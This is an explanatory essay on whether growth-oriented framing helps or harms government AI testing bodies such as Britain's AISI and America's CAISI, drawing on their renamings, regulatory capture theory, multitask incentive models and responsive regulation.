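# Does pro-innovation framing strengthen or weaken government AI oversight?

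## Government AI testing bodies and the two claims about growth language

A government AI testing body is a public unit that examines advanced AI models and tells the rest of government what the models can do and what harm they could help someone cause. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Each was called an "AI Safety Institute" until 2025. Since then, senior officials in both countries have presented the bodies' work as a help to economic growth, AI adoption or national competitiveness. Some AI policy observers think this language helps the bodies survive and stay useful. Others think it makes their staff less willing to report bad news. The disagreement is hard to settle, partly because the two sides often have different changes in mind.

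### What the bodies do and what they cannot do

Under an agreement with the testing body, a company lets the body's staff examine a new model, often before release, and test whether it could help with things like cyber-attacks or biological and chemical weapons. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency that houses CAISI, described the arrangement in May 2026, when CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently handed over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators see what a model can do when it isn't refusing. Staff from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed tests in classified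 settings. The tests gave officials a clearer picture of the technology and gave companies findings they could act on or ignore.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does much the same within a broader research programme. It describes its mission on its home page as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, and it also works on safeguards and on ways to keep AI systems under control.

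AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to the technology secretary. CAISI answers through NIST to the commerce secretary. Transformer reported in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and that no statute sets out its responsibilities. AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, and neither body can require a company to hand over a model, fix it or stop its release.

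In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that encourages but does not require developers to give the government 30 days with a model before release, Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days.

### The renamings

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. His first reason was that the new name fitted the work better. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he described the staff as scientists who study the most serious risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and the possibility that AI could undermine human control. He said they were not there to rule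 on free speech or bias. Kyle (2025) repeated the point about security risks ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee.

Kyle's other reason was economic. He argued that businesses only use technologies they trust, so finding and reducing the risks leads to adoption, and adoption leads to growth. His written statement of 24 February, which the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces, makes a similar argument. It starts with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for building up the AI sector, then argues that none of the prosperity promised in the plan is possible without dealing with the risks.

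It is less clear how much changed in practice. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. But the government also added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

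The American change came on 3 June 2025 and had a different rationale. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI would evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping commercial systems secure. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) also lists CAISI's duties. It would be the industry's main government contact, make voluntary agreements with developers, and test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological or chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems, defend American technology against burdensome regulation abroad, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

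Kyle treated work on risk as necessary for growth, while Lutnick treated earlier rules as an obstacle to growth but still kept the testing. The subjects on their lists overlap heavily, though Kyle spent a good part of his speech on the danger of losing control of AI systems, which Lutnick's list omits.

In the most recent renaming, Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order the same day, and the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* has the full text. Trump said the old term undersold what the technology can do and the opportunities it creates, while the newspaper thought he wanted to improve AI's poor standing with the public. The order changes very little legally, because the new term has the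 same statutory definition as the old one and agencies keep whatever authority they had.

By the next afternoon, *Super intelligence* was the new title of a topic page that NIST first put up in 2017. By 12 October, news reports were also using a new name for the testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order explains "super intelligence" in that name, but not why "innovation" moved ahead of "standards". NIST now uses the new initials for the body's research blog, though a news item on the same page still uses CAISI. CAISI remains the clearer name, since the body went by it from June 2025 until autumn 2026.

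The British and American renamings make a poor controlled comparison because the two ministers made different changes. The British name moved toward security, with growth mentioned in the speeches around it, while the American name moved toward innovation. If AISI did well after February 2025 and CAISI did badly after June 2025, that would not show that growth language is harmless in Britain and harmful in the United States. Some criticism of the British renaming was also unrelated to growth. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, objected to the turn toward defence and national security, arguing that frontier models have security weaknesses of their own.

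### Framing, mandate and placement

Arguments about these bodies also run together framing, mandate and placement, which can change separately.

Framing means how a government describes a body's purpose in its name, in speeches and in strategy papers. Pro-innovation framing presents that purpose as serving growth, adoption or competitiveness. Mandate means the duties that a law or a minister's formal direction gives the body. A promotional mandate is a duty to advance the industry the body oversees, and it is stronger than framing because a minister can hold staff to it. Placement means which department or office controls the body.

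| Change | Framing | Mandate | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2025 | "Safety" becomes "security"; speeches make security a condition of growth | Minister promises the same work, plus a criminal misuse team | Same department |
| US, June 2025 | "Safety" becomes "standards and innovation" | Commerce secretary sets duties that include promoting American AI | Same agency, NIST |
| US, autumn 2026 | "AI" becomes "super intelligence" | Same duties in new words | Commerce on paper, with a growing White House role |

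The June 2025 change affected CAISI's contracts with developers as well as its official language. When CAISI announced its agreements in May 2026, NIST explained that it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives. AISI's home page, by contrast, lists no duty to promote anything, but a body without that duty can still be placed close to growth interests. In the same announcement as the British renaming, Kyle unveiled an agreement with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to bring AI into public services and help the economy grow. A separate Sovereign AI unit had arranged the agreement. AISI tests Anthropic's models, so the same minister was publicly backing both the testing and the growth agreement.

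The autumn 2026 change came closest to a change in wording alone. The duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page match Lutnick's list almost line for line, with "SI" in place of "AI". But control of the body was shifting at the same time, which makes the effect of the new wording hard to isolate. CNA, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relayed a report that the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November, two former officials said that an informal reporting line to the White House now existed, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

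Some advocates of stronger oversight care more about which department houses a testing body than about its name. Transformer reported that some members of Congress had considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth, which could conflict with safety.

### The two claims

Defenders of growth language argue that it helps testing bodies that lack legal powers. These bodies depend on ministers for funding and on developers to share models voluntarily. A government focused on growth may well underfund a body that seems to hinder growth, and a company has little reason to share an unreleased model with people who seem to be collecting evidence against it. Growth language reassures both. It can also be sincere. If customers avoid AI they don't trust, honestly reporting flaws helps adoption in the long run, and a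 testing body that hid them would also be failing at its economic purpose.

Kyle most clearly holds the part about trust. On the American case, Chris MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, saw the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name, with support from both parties, industry groups and the public. This view leaves open whether the new name had anything to do with that continuity.

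Kyle also assured his audience that testing was not a barrier to market access or innovation. Critics object to this kind of language because they think staff, developers and other officials learn from it what counts as success. They argue that oversight can weaken without a minister suppressing a report. If a unit's job is to be the industry's point of contact, and its future access depends on good relations with a few companies, its staff have reasons to soften a finding, withhold it, or not run the test at all, and outsiders can't see that a test wasn't run. A unit's survival doesn't show that its oversight works, since it may survive because its work bothers nobody.

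Paulo Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, criticized the American renaming as a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. A month earlier, the day after Lutnick's announcement, Carvao (2025) had found the secretary's language somewhat contradictory because it both freed innovators from security standards and held them to those standards. These criticisms are evidence about priorities, but they don't show that any finding was softened. The reasons for expecting softened findings come from the theory of regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence steers its regulator away from the public interest.

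Testing either claim requires knowing what would have happened without the growth language, which nobody can observe. A government that wants growth above all will choose growth language, and it will also choose the testing body's budget, director and reporting lines. If CAISI weakened after June 2025, the government's priorities may have caused both the weakening and the language.

### Five outcomes

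Oversight means finding out what developers' systems do, reporting it, and being able to change what happens next. Five outcomes bear on whether it has grown stronger or weaker: the testing body's survival and budget, its access to models, the depth of its testing, its willingness to publish unwelcome findings, and its ability to impose consequences on developers. The defenders of growth language have their most natural case on survival and access, which are preconditions for oversight. The critics worry mostly about the other three outcomes, so both sides could be right.

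A testing body's survival and budget are the easiest measures to check and to overrate. In 2026, Transformer judged that CAISI was not under threat but that the administration had sidelined it.

Access covers which developers let the body in, how long before release, and on what terms. Depth covers what evaluators can do once they are in: whether they get a version of the model without safeguards, how much time they have, and whether they can follow up on what they find. A body can easily have one without the other. A total of 40 evaluations, for example, doesn't show whether each took a day or a month.

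Publication should be judged by whether the body releases results that a developer, or its own minister, would rather keep private, and whether it names the models. In his Munich speech, Kyle disclosed the unfavourable finding that every model AISI had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards, but he named none of them. He also said that results from tests of models from around the world would go to allies and not to the public. In the United States, Transformer reported, the administration stopped CAISI's model reports in June 2026.

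Testing bodies can make a developer change, delay or withdraw a product only by working through someone else. In 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before it went offline, according to Transformer, but its results apparently had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among the president's advisers. AISI has had more success working indirectly. It feeds its work to regulators and to Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. Those documents contain only what the companies chose to publish, though, so part of the gap may be findings that CAISI passed on privately.

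## Capture theory and the problem of one body with two jobs

Critics who expect growth language to soften a testing body's findings rely on two theories. Capture theory explains how an industry sways the officials who oversee it. Economists' work on multitask incentives explains how officials behave when their employer gives them two jobs and rewards one more than the other, even without pressure from industry. The difference matters for AISI and CAISI because ministers write promotional mandates and may do so without any company asking.

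### Why a small industry beats a large public

The modern theory starts with George Stigler, a Chicago economist who treated regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. The state can tax, subsidise, forbid and compel, so every industry has a reason to want some of that power on its side. Stigler (1971) concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, though most people now associate the idea with him.

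The argument depends on group size. Suppose a rule moves £100 million a year from ten million customers to five firms. Each customer loses £10, which is hardly enough to justify writing to a politician, while each firm gains £20 million, which is enough to justify hiring several lobbyists. ProMarket (2021), the University of Chicago's journal on competition and regulation, traces this step to Mancur Olson, who argued that compact groups organise more easily than scattered ones.

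The AI industry has the structure Stigler described, with a few leading developers on one side and the whole public on the other. But Stigler's firms wanted more regulation, because rules kept rivals out. His main examples were weight limits for trucks and the licensing of occupations. Carpenter and Moss (2014) note in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that these were mostly laws passed by state legislatures, so they are weak evidence about how an agency's staff behave. A testing body with no licensing power also cannot protect firms from rivals. Developers could instead want gentle scrutiny, an endorsement and help against foreign rules. Carpenter and Moss call influence that weakens oversight in this way "corrosive capture", and they think most of the recent alarm about capture has concerned this kind.

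Stigler probably overclaimed, and a ProMarket retrospective lists this first among five weaknesses of his article. Five years after the article appeared, Peltzman turned its informal argument into a model in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* and found a limit to what the winning group can take. The more a politician transfers to an industry, the more opposition the transfer provokes, and the more the industry must spend to quiet it. Past some point, another favour loses the politician more support than it gains, so the industry gets only part of what it wants.

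Peltzman later moved further from Stigler's sweeping version of capture theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his point that rules can do good on balance and still favour large firms. American drug approval, for example, makes medicines safer, but big companies bear its costs far more easily than small innovators do. Peltzman's version implies that a testing body's oversight would soften only partly, because a minister who wants to please developers must also consider voters who fear AI, probably more so after a visible accident.

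### What an agency's staff can hide

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole looked more closely inside the agency than Stigler or Peltzman had, using a model of a legislature, a regulatory agency and a firm. The firm knows its own costs, but the legislature doesn't. The agency's job is to find them out, though it sometimes learns nothing. Its staff can't invent evidence, but they can hide it, and the legislature can't tell whether an agency that reports nothing found nothing or hid what it found.

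The firm gains from the agency's silence, because a legislature that doesn't know the firm is efficient will pay it too generously. If silence is worth 10 to the firm, it can offer the agency's officials anything up to 10 in future jobs, an easy life or public praise. The legislature can respond by rewarding officials more for reporting than the firm can offer for silence, or by making the secret worth less to the firm. Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* shows that fear of capture pushes a legislature to reduce what interest groups stand to gain. One way is to reimburse more of the firm's costs and let it keep less of its savings, which weakens its incentive to be efficient but also means it gains less from hiding its efficiency.

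In the working-paper version, Laffont and Tirole reject Stigler's view that the highest bidder gets its way in the market for regulation, because an interest group's power also depends on what it wants. A group has more power when it benefits from the legislature staying ignorant, since an agency's staff can keep the legislature ignorant by doing nothing. The model also allows for groups outside the industry, which can pull officials the other way.

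The parallel with AI testing is close. A developer knows more about its model than a minister does, evaluators stand between them, and a minister who receives no alarming report can't easily tell whether there was nothing alarming to find. The stakes are smaller, though, because AISI and CAISI cannot stop a release. Their silence spares a developer only some embarrassment, the cost of a repair, and perhaps the loss of a government contract. Legal powers to block a product would let testing bodies do more with their findings, but would also give companies much more reason to court their staff, making protection against influence more important.

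### Influence without a bribe

The officials Laffont and Tirole describe knowingly hide information. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, by the American law professor James Kwak, describes a social mechanism that is harder to see. Kwak was trying to explain how financial supervisors behaved before the 2008 crisis. He argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they count as members of their own group, people they know personally, and people whose standing they admire. An official who comes to share an industry's outlook this way will make industry-friendly decisions in good conscience. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that such influence can lead to the same outcomes as traditional capture without any corruption.

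The idea of regulatory capture is older than the term. Carpenter and Moss quote an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, then a young federal regulator. Olney expected the commission to increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged, and thought it would shield the railroads from harsher laws. Scholars have cited the letter for decades as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss object that it proves only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted capture.

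Kwak's version of capture theory offers critics of pro-innovation framing the most support because it treats language as a source of influence over regulators. Carpenter and Moss suggest that cultural capture works by shaping assumptions and vocabularies, and that firms will use it more readily to weaken rules than to build barriers, since every firm can agree on a message of lower costs. Staff at a testing body whose name and strategy papers stress innovation encounter that vocabulary every day. Evaluators of advanced models also need much the same training as the developers' own researchers, so the two groups are likely to share an outlook whatever the body is called.

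Kwak said in 2013 that the hard part of writing the chapter was telling cultural capture apart from ideology, since some officials simply believe in light regulation. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) fully concedes "the identification problem", noting that every regulatory decision has several sufficient causes and that data on officials' social lives hardly exist. He also told ProMarket that he thought cultural capture had become less prevalent. The identification problem is worse for AI testing bodies, where the growth language comes from elected ministers who appear to believe it. If CAISI's staff came to think like the industry, they might have learned it from the industry or from the commerce secretary.

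### Two jobs and one set of rewards

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, a paper about employment rather than regulators, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why so many employers pay a flat wage when the theory of the time favoured paying for results. They argue that most jobs contain several tasks, and a strong reward for one draws effort away from the rest. Schoolteachers paid by test scores, for example, will teach to the test at the expense of curiosity and clear thinking, which are harder to score.

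Take an official who divides working time between promoting AI (t₁) and examining models for dangers (t₂). Each hour of promotion earns a reward of α₁ and each hour of examination earns α₂, where "reward" covers pay, advancement, a bigger budget and a minister's praise. The effort cost C depends on total hours, however the official divides them. The official then chooses hours to maximise

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

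An extra hour is equally tiring in either task. If promotion pays more, the official gains α₁ − α₂ by moving an hour out of examination, at no extra cost, and gains the same again by moving the next hour. The moves stop only when t₂ reaches zero. Both tasks get done only if

α₁ = α₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂)

where C′ is the cost of one more hour. The marginal rewards have to match.

The result that officials abandon the second task completely depends on assuming that hours spent on the two tasks are perfect substitutes. In practice, officials whose tasks compete only partly will shift only some of their time, and many enjoy part of their work enough to do it unrewarded. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for that enjoyment, and the matching rewards for the two tasks can then both be zero. An official on a flat salary, with no reward tied to either task, will do a fair amount of both.

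An employer might try to fix the imbalance by raising the reward for examination, but that requires measuring it. Agreements signed, companies met and evaluations completed are all easy to count. Care is much harder to count, and so is a danger that an evaluator would have found with another week. When the employer can measure only the first task, the best reward for it is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

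B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more of each task. C₁₂ measures how much more tiring each task becomes when the official works on the other, and C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each becomes tiring by itself. In the denominator, r is the official's dislike of risk and σ₁² is the noise in the measurement. The denominator only shrinks the answer, so the numerator determines whether the employer should reward or discourage promotion. Suppose promotion is worth 10 and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half. If examination is worth 6, the numerator is 10 − 3 = 7, and the employer should still reward promotion, but less strongly. If examination is worth 24, the numerator is 10 − 12 = −2, and the employer should discourage promotion even though it has value.

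So a government can sincerely want both growth and careful testing and still do harm by rewarding the testing body for growth. This result depends on C₁₂ being positive, meaning that the two tasks compete. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks help each other, and rewarding promotion also increases examination. Kyle's argument from trust to adoption assumes that they help each other. The tasks may compete in the short term and help each other in the long term. A published flaw could embarrass a company and a minister this month but raise trust in AI over five years, and officials usually face review within the year. Field studies are needed to measure how strongly real inspectors respond to such rewards.

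*The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) presents a related model that replaces bonuses with reputation, which suits public servants better. Officials work hard because good results persuade outsiders that they are capable. Giving an agency several missions weakens this motive, and the damage is worse when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders don't know which ones the agency is really pursuing. Results are then poor evidence of talent, so extra effort earns officials little credit. Agencies with many missions also have less autonomy.

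CAISI fits this description fairly well. Its duties range from testing models for weapons risks to defending American firms against foreign regulation, and no statute ranks them. The reports in late 2026 of a line of control to the White House would match the prediction about autonomy, though a new administration priority could explain them equally well. Dewatripont and colleagues also find that agencies benefit from professionalisation, which gives them a sense of mission, and from specialised jobs for their officials. A testing body staffed by scientists who care about their peers' opinions has some protection that a trade office would lack.

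### An illustrative example: reporting a bad finding

The two theories come together in the decision of one official who has found something bad. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the official reports the finding only if

chance that concealment comes out × blame if it does > political cost of reporting

Suppose an official who stays silent about a bad finding has a 5% chance of being exposed and would then face 100 units of blame. The expected blame is 5 units, so the official reports the finding if doing so brings only 3 units of trouble with the minister and the developer. Now suppose the minister gives the body a duty to promote growth. A bad finding then looks like a failure at part of the job, and the trouble from reporting rises to 8 units. The official stays silent, without having become less honest or received an offer from a company.

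| Situation | Chance of exposure | Blame | Expected blame | Cost of reporting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth duty | 5% | 100 | 5 | 3 | Report |
| Growth duty | 5% | 100 | 5 | 8 | Silence |
| Growth duty, exposure more likely | 10% | 100 | 10 | 8 | Report |
| Growth duty, minister has promised the public safe AI | 5% | 200 | 10 | 8 | Report |
| No growth duty, official will probably have moved on | 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 3 | Silence |

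The effect of the growth duty reverses if the chance of exposure rises above 8%. Other testers working on the same model would raise it that far, and colleagues willing to speak out or a rule that every result goes to a second office might too. The row on the minister's promise illustrates the defenders' argument. Growth language that rests on public trust can raise the penalty for a cover-up as well as the penalty for candour, and the net effect depends on which rises more. The last row shows that silence can have other causes, because an official who expects to have left before the truth emerges may stay silent even without a growth duty.

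The example also shows how framing can differ from mandate. If new language in speeches raises the burden of reporting only from 3 to 4, the official still reports and nothing observable changes. The growth duty suppresses some findings but not all. At 5% exposure and a burden of 3, the official reports any finding that carries more than 60 units of blame, while at a burden of 8 the official reports only those above 160. The most alarming results still reach the minister. The ones that disappear are middling, such as a safeguard that fails more often than the company claims, or a capability that is worrying but not yet dangerous. Anyone who judged a testing body by its most dramatic reports would not notice that these were missing.

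The condition leaves out conscience and treats reporting as a single act, when an official may tell the minister privately and tell the public nothing. It also assumes the official estimates probabilities that people rarely estimate. It is useful mainly for showing which quantities have to change.

### What would count as proof of capture

Theories of capture are easy to propose and hard to refute, so Carpenter and Moss proposed a test. They define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and toward its own. Someone alleging capture should define the public interest in a way that evidence or argument could refute, show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted intentionally and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part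 of the shift. Neither a motive nor a benefit to the industry is enough to show capture. They cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They apply the same test to cultural capture.

CAISI's June 2025 change meets part of the definition of capture. One could reasonably propose, subject to challenge, that the public is better off when officials learn of serious dangers before a model's release and can say so. The commerce secretary's statement shows that the body's formal duties moved toward the industry's interests, most plainly in the promise to resist burdensome foreign rules. It is harder to establish whether the testing itself moved away from the public interest. The evidence that industry brought about the change is the weakest. Industry groups supported the institute's survival, which is different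 from asking for softer tests, and the administration had its own reasons for the change. Carpenter and Moss also think deregulation through elected politicians is less likely to count as capture than deregulation an agency starts itself, since voters can approve or reject it.

Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture may be too strict. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, the New Rambler's review of their book, calls their definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that they could hardly name an uncontroversial case that meets it. Their closest candidate is the defunct Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market, and even there they say that proof of the industry's intent and action "remains elusive". Carpenter and Moss accept that they may under-diagnose capture, and think over-diagnosis is the more common error. That position is fair for scholars judging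 whether capture has occurred, but it suits a government designing a testing body less well, since the government can act on a risk without proving that the harm has already happened.

They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholly new regime, from weak capture, where regulation still does some good but less than it could. In the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far rarer. A testing body that reported the worst dangers but left out moderate ones would be weakly captured if the industry had caused the omission. If the growth duty alone had caused it, the public would lose just as much, but it would not be capture.

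### What AI policy experts have seen

The most direct evidence on capture in AI comes from an interview study, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). Kevin Wei, then a fellow at the research institute RAND, interviewed 17 people online in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They were two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, six people from American think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, three from European civil society and one from a British think tank. The team did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei asked what the public interest in AI regulation was, which companies were involved and what they wanted. He then showed interviewees a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

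The study sorts captured outcomes into the content of policy, its enforcement, and the structure of the institutions that carry it out. Most interviewees worried about content, specifically that rules would be too weak or never arrive. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. None suggested that companies were then seeking capture through institutional structure, which would include a change to a testing body's duties. The interviews took place more than a year before CAISI received its new duties, so this finding applies only to early 2024.

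| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it (of 17) | What interviewees described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warnings that rules would lose a race with China; steering debate toward chosen risks |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Company money and computing power shaping research |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of models and training data |
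| Status | 7 | Deference to technical "builders" and well-known executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsored articles and co-hosted events |

Agenda-setting is the channel closest to pro-innovation framing. Interviewees said that companies present safety and innovation as opposites and appeal to national competitiveness, and officials in both countries have used some of the same themes. But most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues caution against saying so. No interviewee suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry as Kwak thought financial regulators had identified with banks. One saw a hint of this among private auditors of AI systems, who attend the same events as the companies and whose work is much like a testing body's.

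The counts show how often a channel came up, not how well it works. Interviewees chose from a table, so the counts partly reflect what was on it. The sample was small and not random. The interviewees also disagreed about the goals of AI regulation. They named 14, and only harm prevention came up in more than seven interviews. That disagreement makes the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test, an account of the public interest, especially hard to pass in AI.

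Two years later, a larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories. The team read 100 news articles and marked 249 instances by hand. The two most common categories were influence over how people talk and think about AI, and the evasion or contentious reading of existing laws. The arguments that most often accompanied the instances were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires restraint. These findings agree with what Wei's interviewees said about agenda-setting. But press coverage favours conflict, and the same team wrote and applied the categories. Counting "regulation stifles innovation" as a rationalisation of capture also assumes that capture took place, when a minister can use the phrase because he believes it.

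Writers on AI also draw opposite lessons from the theory. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's superior knowledge make AI especially prone to capture, so lawmakers who rush to protect the public may hand influence to the companies whose expertise they need. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses capture as one argument against a central AI regulator, but expects much of the pressure to come from outside the technology industry. It argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out rivals, whereas AI threatens the incomes of teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, who would press a powerful regulator to restrain it. That pressure would push a testing body to be stricter, but these groups would have little reason to lobby a body that cannot block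 a product.

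## Responsive regulation for bodies without legal powers

Defenders of growth language want testing bodies to stay on good terms with developers, and the best-known theory of how regulators should treat firms partly supports them. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the American lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued that regulators should normally begin with persuasion, and that persuasion works because firms know the regulator can take stronger action. AISI and CAISI can try to persuade developers, but they can do very little if persuasion fails.

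### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite drew the regulator's options as a pyramid. If a safety inspector finds a factory machine without a guard, the inspector starts at the wide base by explaining the danger and asking the manager to fit one. Most cases end there. If the manager does nothing, the inspector sends a warning letter that records the breach and the penalty that will follow if it continues. The next layers up are a civil fine, criminal prosecution and suspension of the factory's licence. At the tip, the regulator revokes the licence and the factory closes. Each layer is narrower than the one below because the regulator should need it less often. A firm that starts to cooperate can move back down the pyramid.

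Responsive regulation starts with persuasion and escalates to punishment because firms have mixed motives. Punishing at once insults managers who would have fixed the problem anyway, and they respond by contesting everything and doing the minimum. But if a regulator only persuades, some managers will work out that ignoring its advice is cheaper than following it. Persuasion is also cheap to try, and a fine looks fairer after a firm has refused a polite request.

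Ayres and Braithwaite took the reasoning about sanctions from the political scientist John Scholz, who had treated enforcement as a repeated game. In an invented example, a firm earns 3 in a year when it complies and the inspector trusts it, 5 in a year when it cheats a trusting inspector, and 0 in a year when it complies under strict enforcement. Over two years, a firm that always complies earns 6, while a firm that cheats in the first year and then complies under strict enforcement to win back the inspector's trust earns 5. The inspector therefore never has to get strict with a firm that understands this. If strict enforcement isn't available, the firm can cheat both years and earn 10.

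A regulator with severe powers can be gentle, and Ayres and Braithwaite called such a regulator a "benign big gun". They thought the moderate sanctions in the middle of the pyramid mattered too. An agency that can only close a business will rarely do so, because closing a factory over one machine guard would be absurd, and the factory's managers know that.

### A seat for the public

Cooperation of this kind requires the same officials to deal with the same firms for years and to have some discretion over how to respond. Ayres and Braithwaite saw that these conditions also encourage regulatory capture. A government could guard against capture by rotating inspectors or removing their discretion, but it would also lose the cooperation.

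Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for regulatory capture, tripartism, brings in a public interest group, such as a trade union in workplace safety or an environmental group in pollution control. The group gets the same information as the regulator, takes part in its negotiations with the firm, and has the same right to sue the firm. An official who wanted to go easy on a firm would have to do so in front of a group that could object and sue. The group could also be captured, or could be so hostile that it wrecks the cooperation between regulator and firm, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its role.

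AI testing mostly involves only a company and a government. Outside groups can comment on what ministers announce, but that is much weaker than seeing the test results. Full tripartism would be difficult to arrange, because an unreleased model is a trade secret and a detailed account of how it helps someone make a pathogen is itself dangerous. A few security-cleared outsiders, or a parliamentary committee sitting in private, could still see results without publishing them. Giving outside groups the right to sue would add little for now, because a developer that ignores AISI's advice breaks no law.

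### Tests and criticism of the theory

Many regulators adopted the pyramid before anyone had tested it much. Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker made the best-known attempt to test it in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009). They used a survey of about a thousand large Australian businesses to study firms' dealings with the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law and can take firms to court.

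Nielsen and Parker found two theories in Ayres and Braithwaite's work. In the tit-for-tat version, the regulator matches its toughness to the firm's behaviour, and firms comply because it is in their interest. In the restorative version, the regulator listens, treats the firm with respect and lets it make amends, and firms comply because they come to accept the rules. The survey asked firms how the commission had treated them, what they thought of it, and what they had done about compliance.

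Few firms described anything like tit-for-tat enforcement. Among those that did, Nielsen and Parker found small and tentative signs of better compliance behaviour. Restorative treatment was associated with better attitudes toward the regulator, but not with better behaviour, so developers' praise for a testing body may not mean that they behave better. The evidence is modest because firms reported on their own conduct, and a survey at one point in time can't show whether the treatment changed the firm or the firm's conduct led to the treatment. All of the firms also dealt with a regulator that could sue, so the study has no example of persuasion without legal powers.

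Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, two British legal scholars, criticised the theory on other grounds in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008). They thought escalating one step at a time could be a mistake where the possible harm is catastrophic, because the regulator may not get a second chance. Firms often care more about their competitors and the habits of their industry than about the regulator's actions, so a sanction may not have the intended effect. Many regulators lack the money or legal power to escalate, or share the field with other agencies that are sending different signals. A regulator that has prosecuted a firm may also find it hard to go back to friendly advice.

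Baldwin and Black pointed out that enforcement includes detecting the problem, choosing tools, checking whether they work and changing them if they don't. The enforcement pyramid mainly covers what happens after the regulator has found a problem. For AI testing bodies, detecting problems is the hard part, because they usually need the developer's consent to examine a system.

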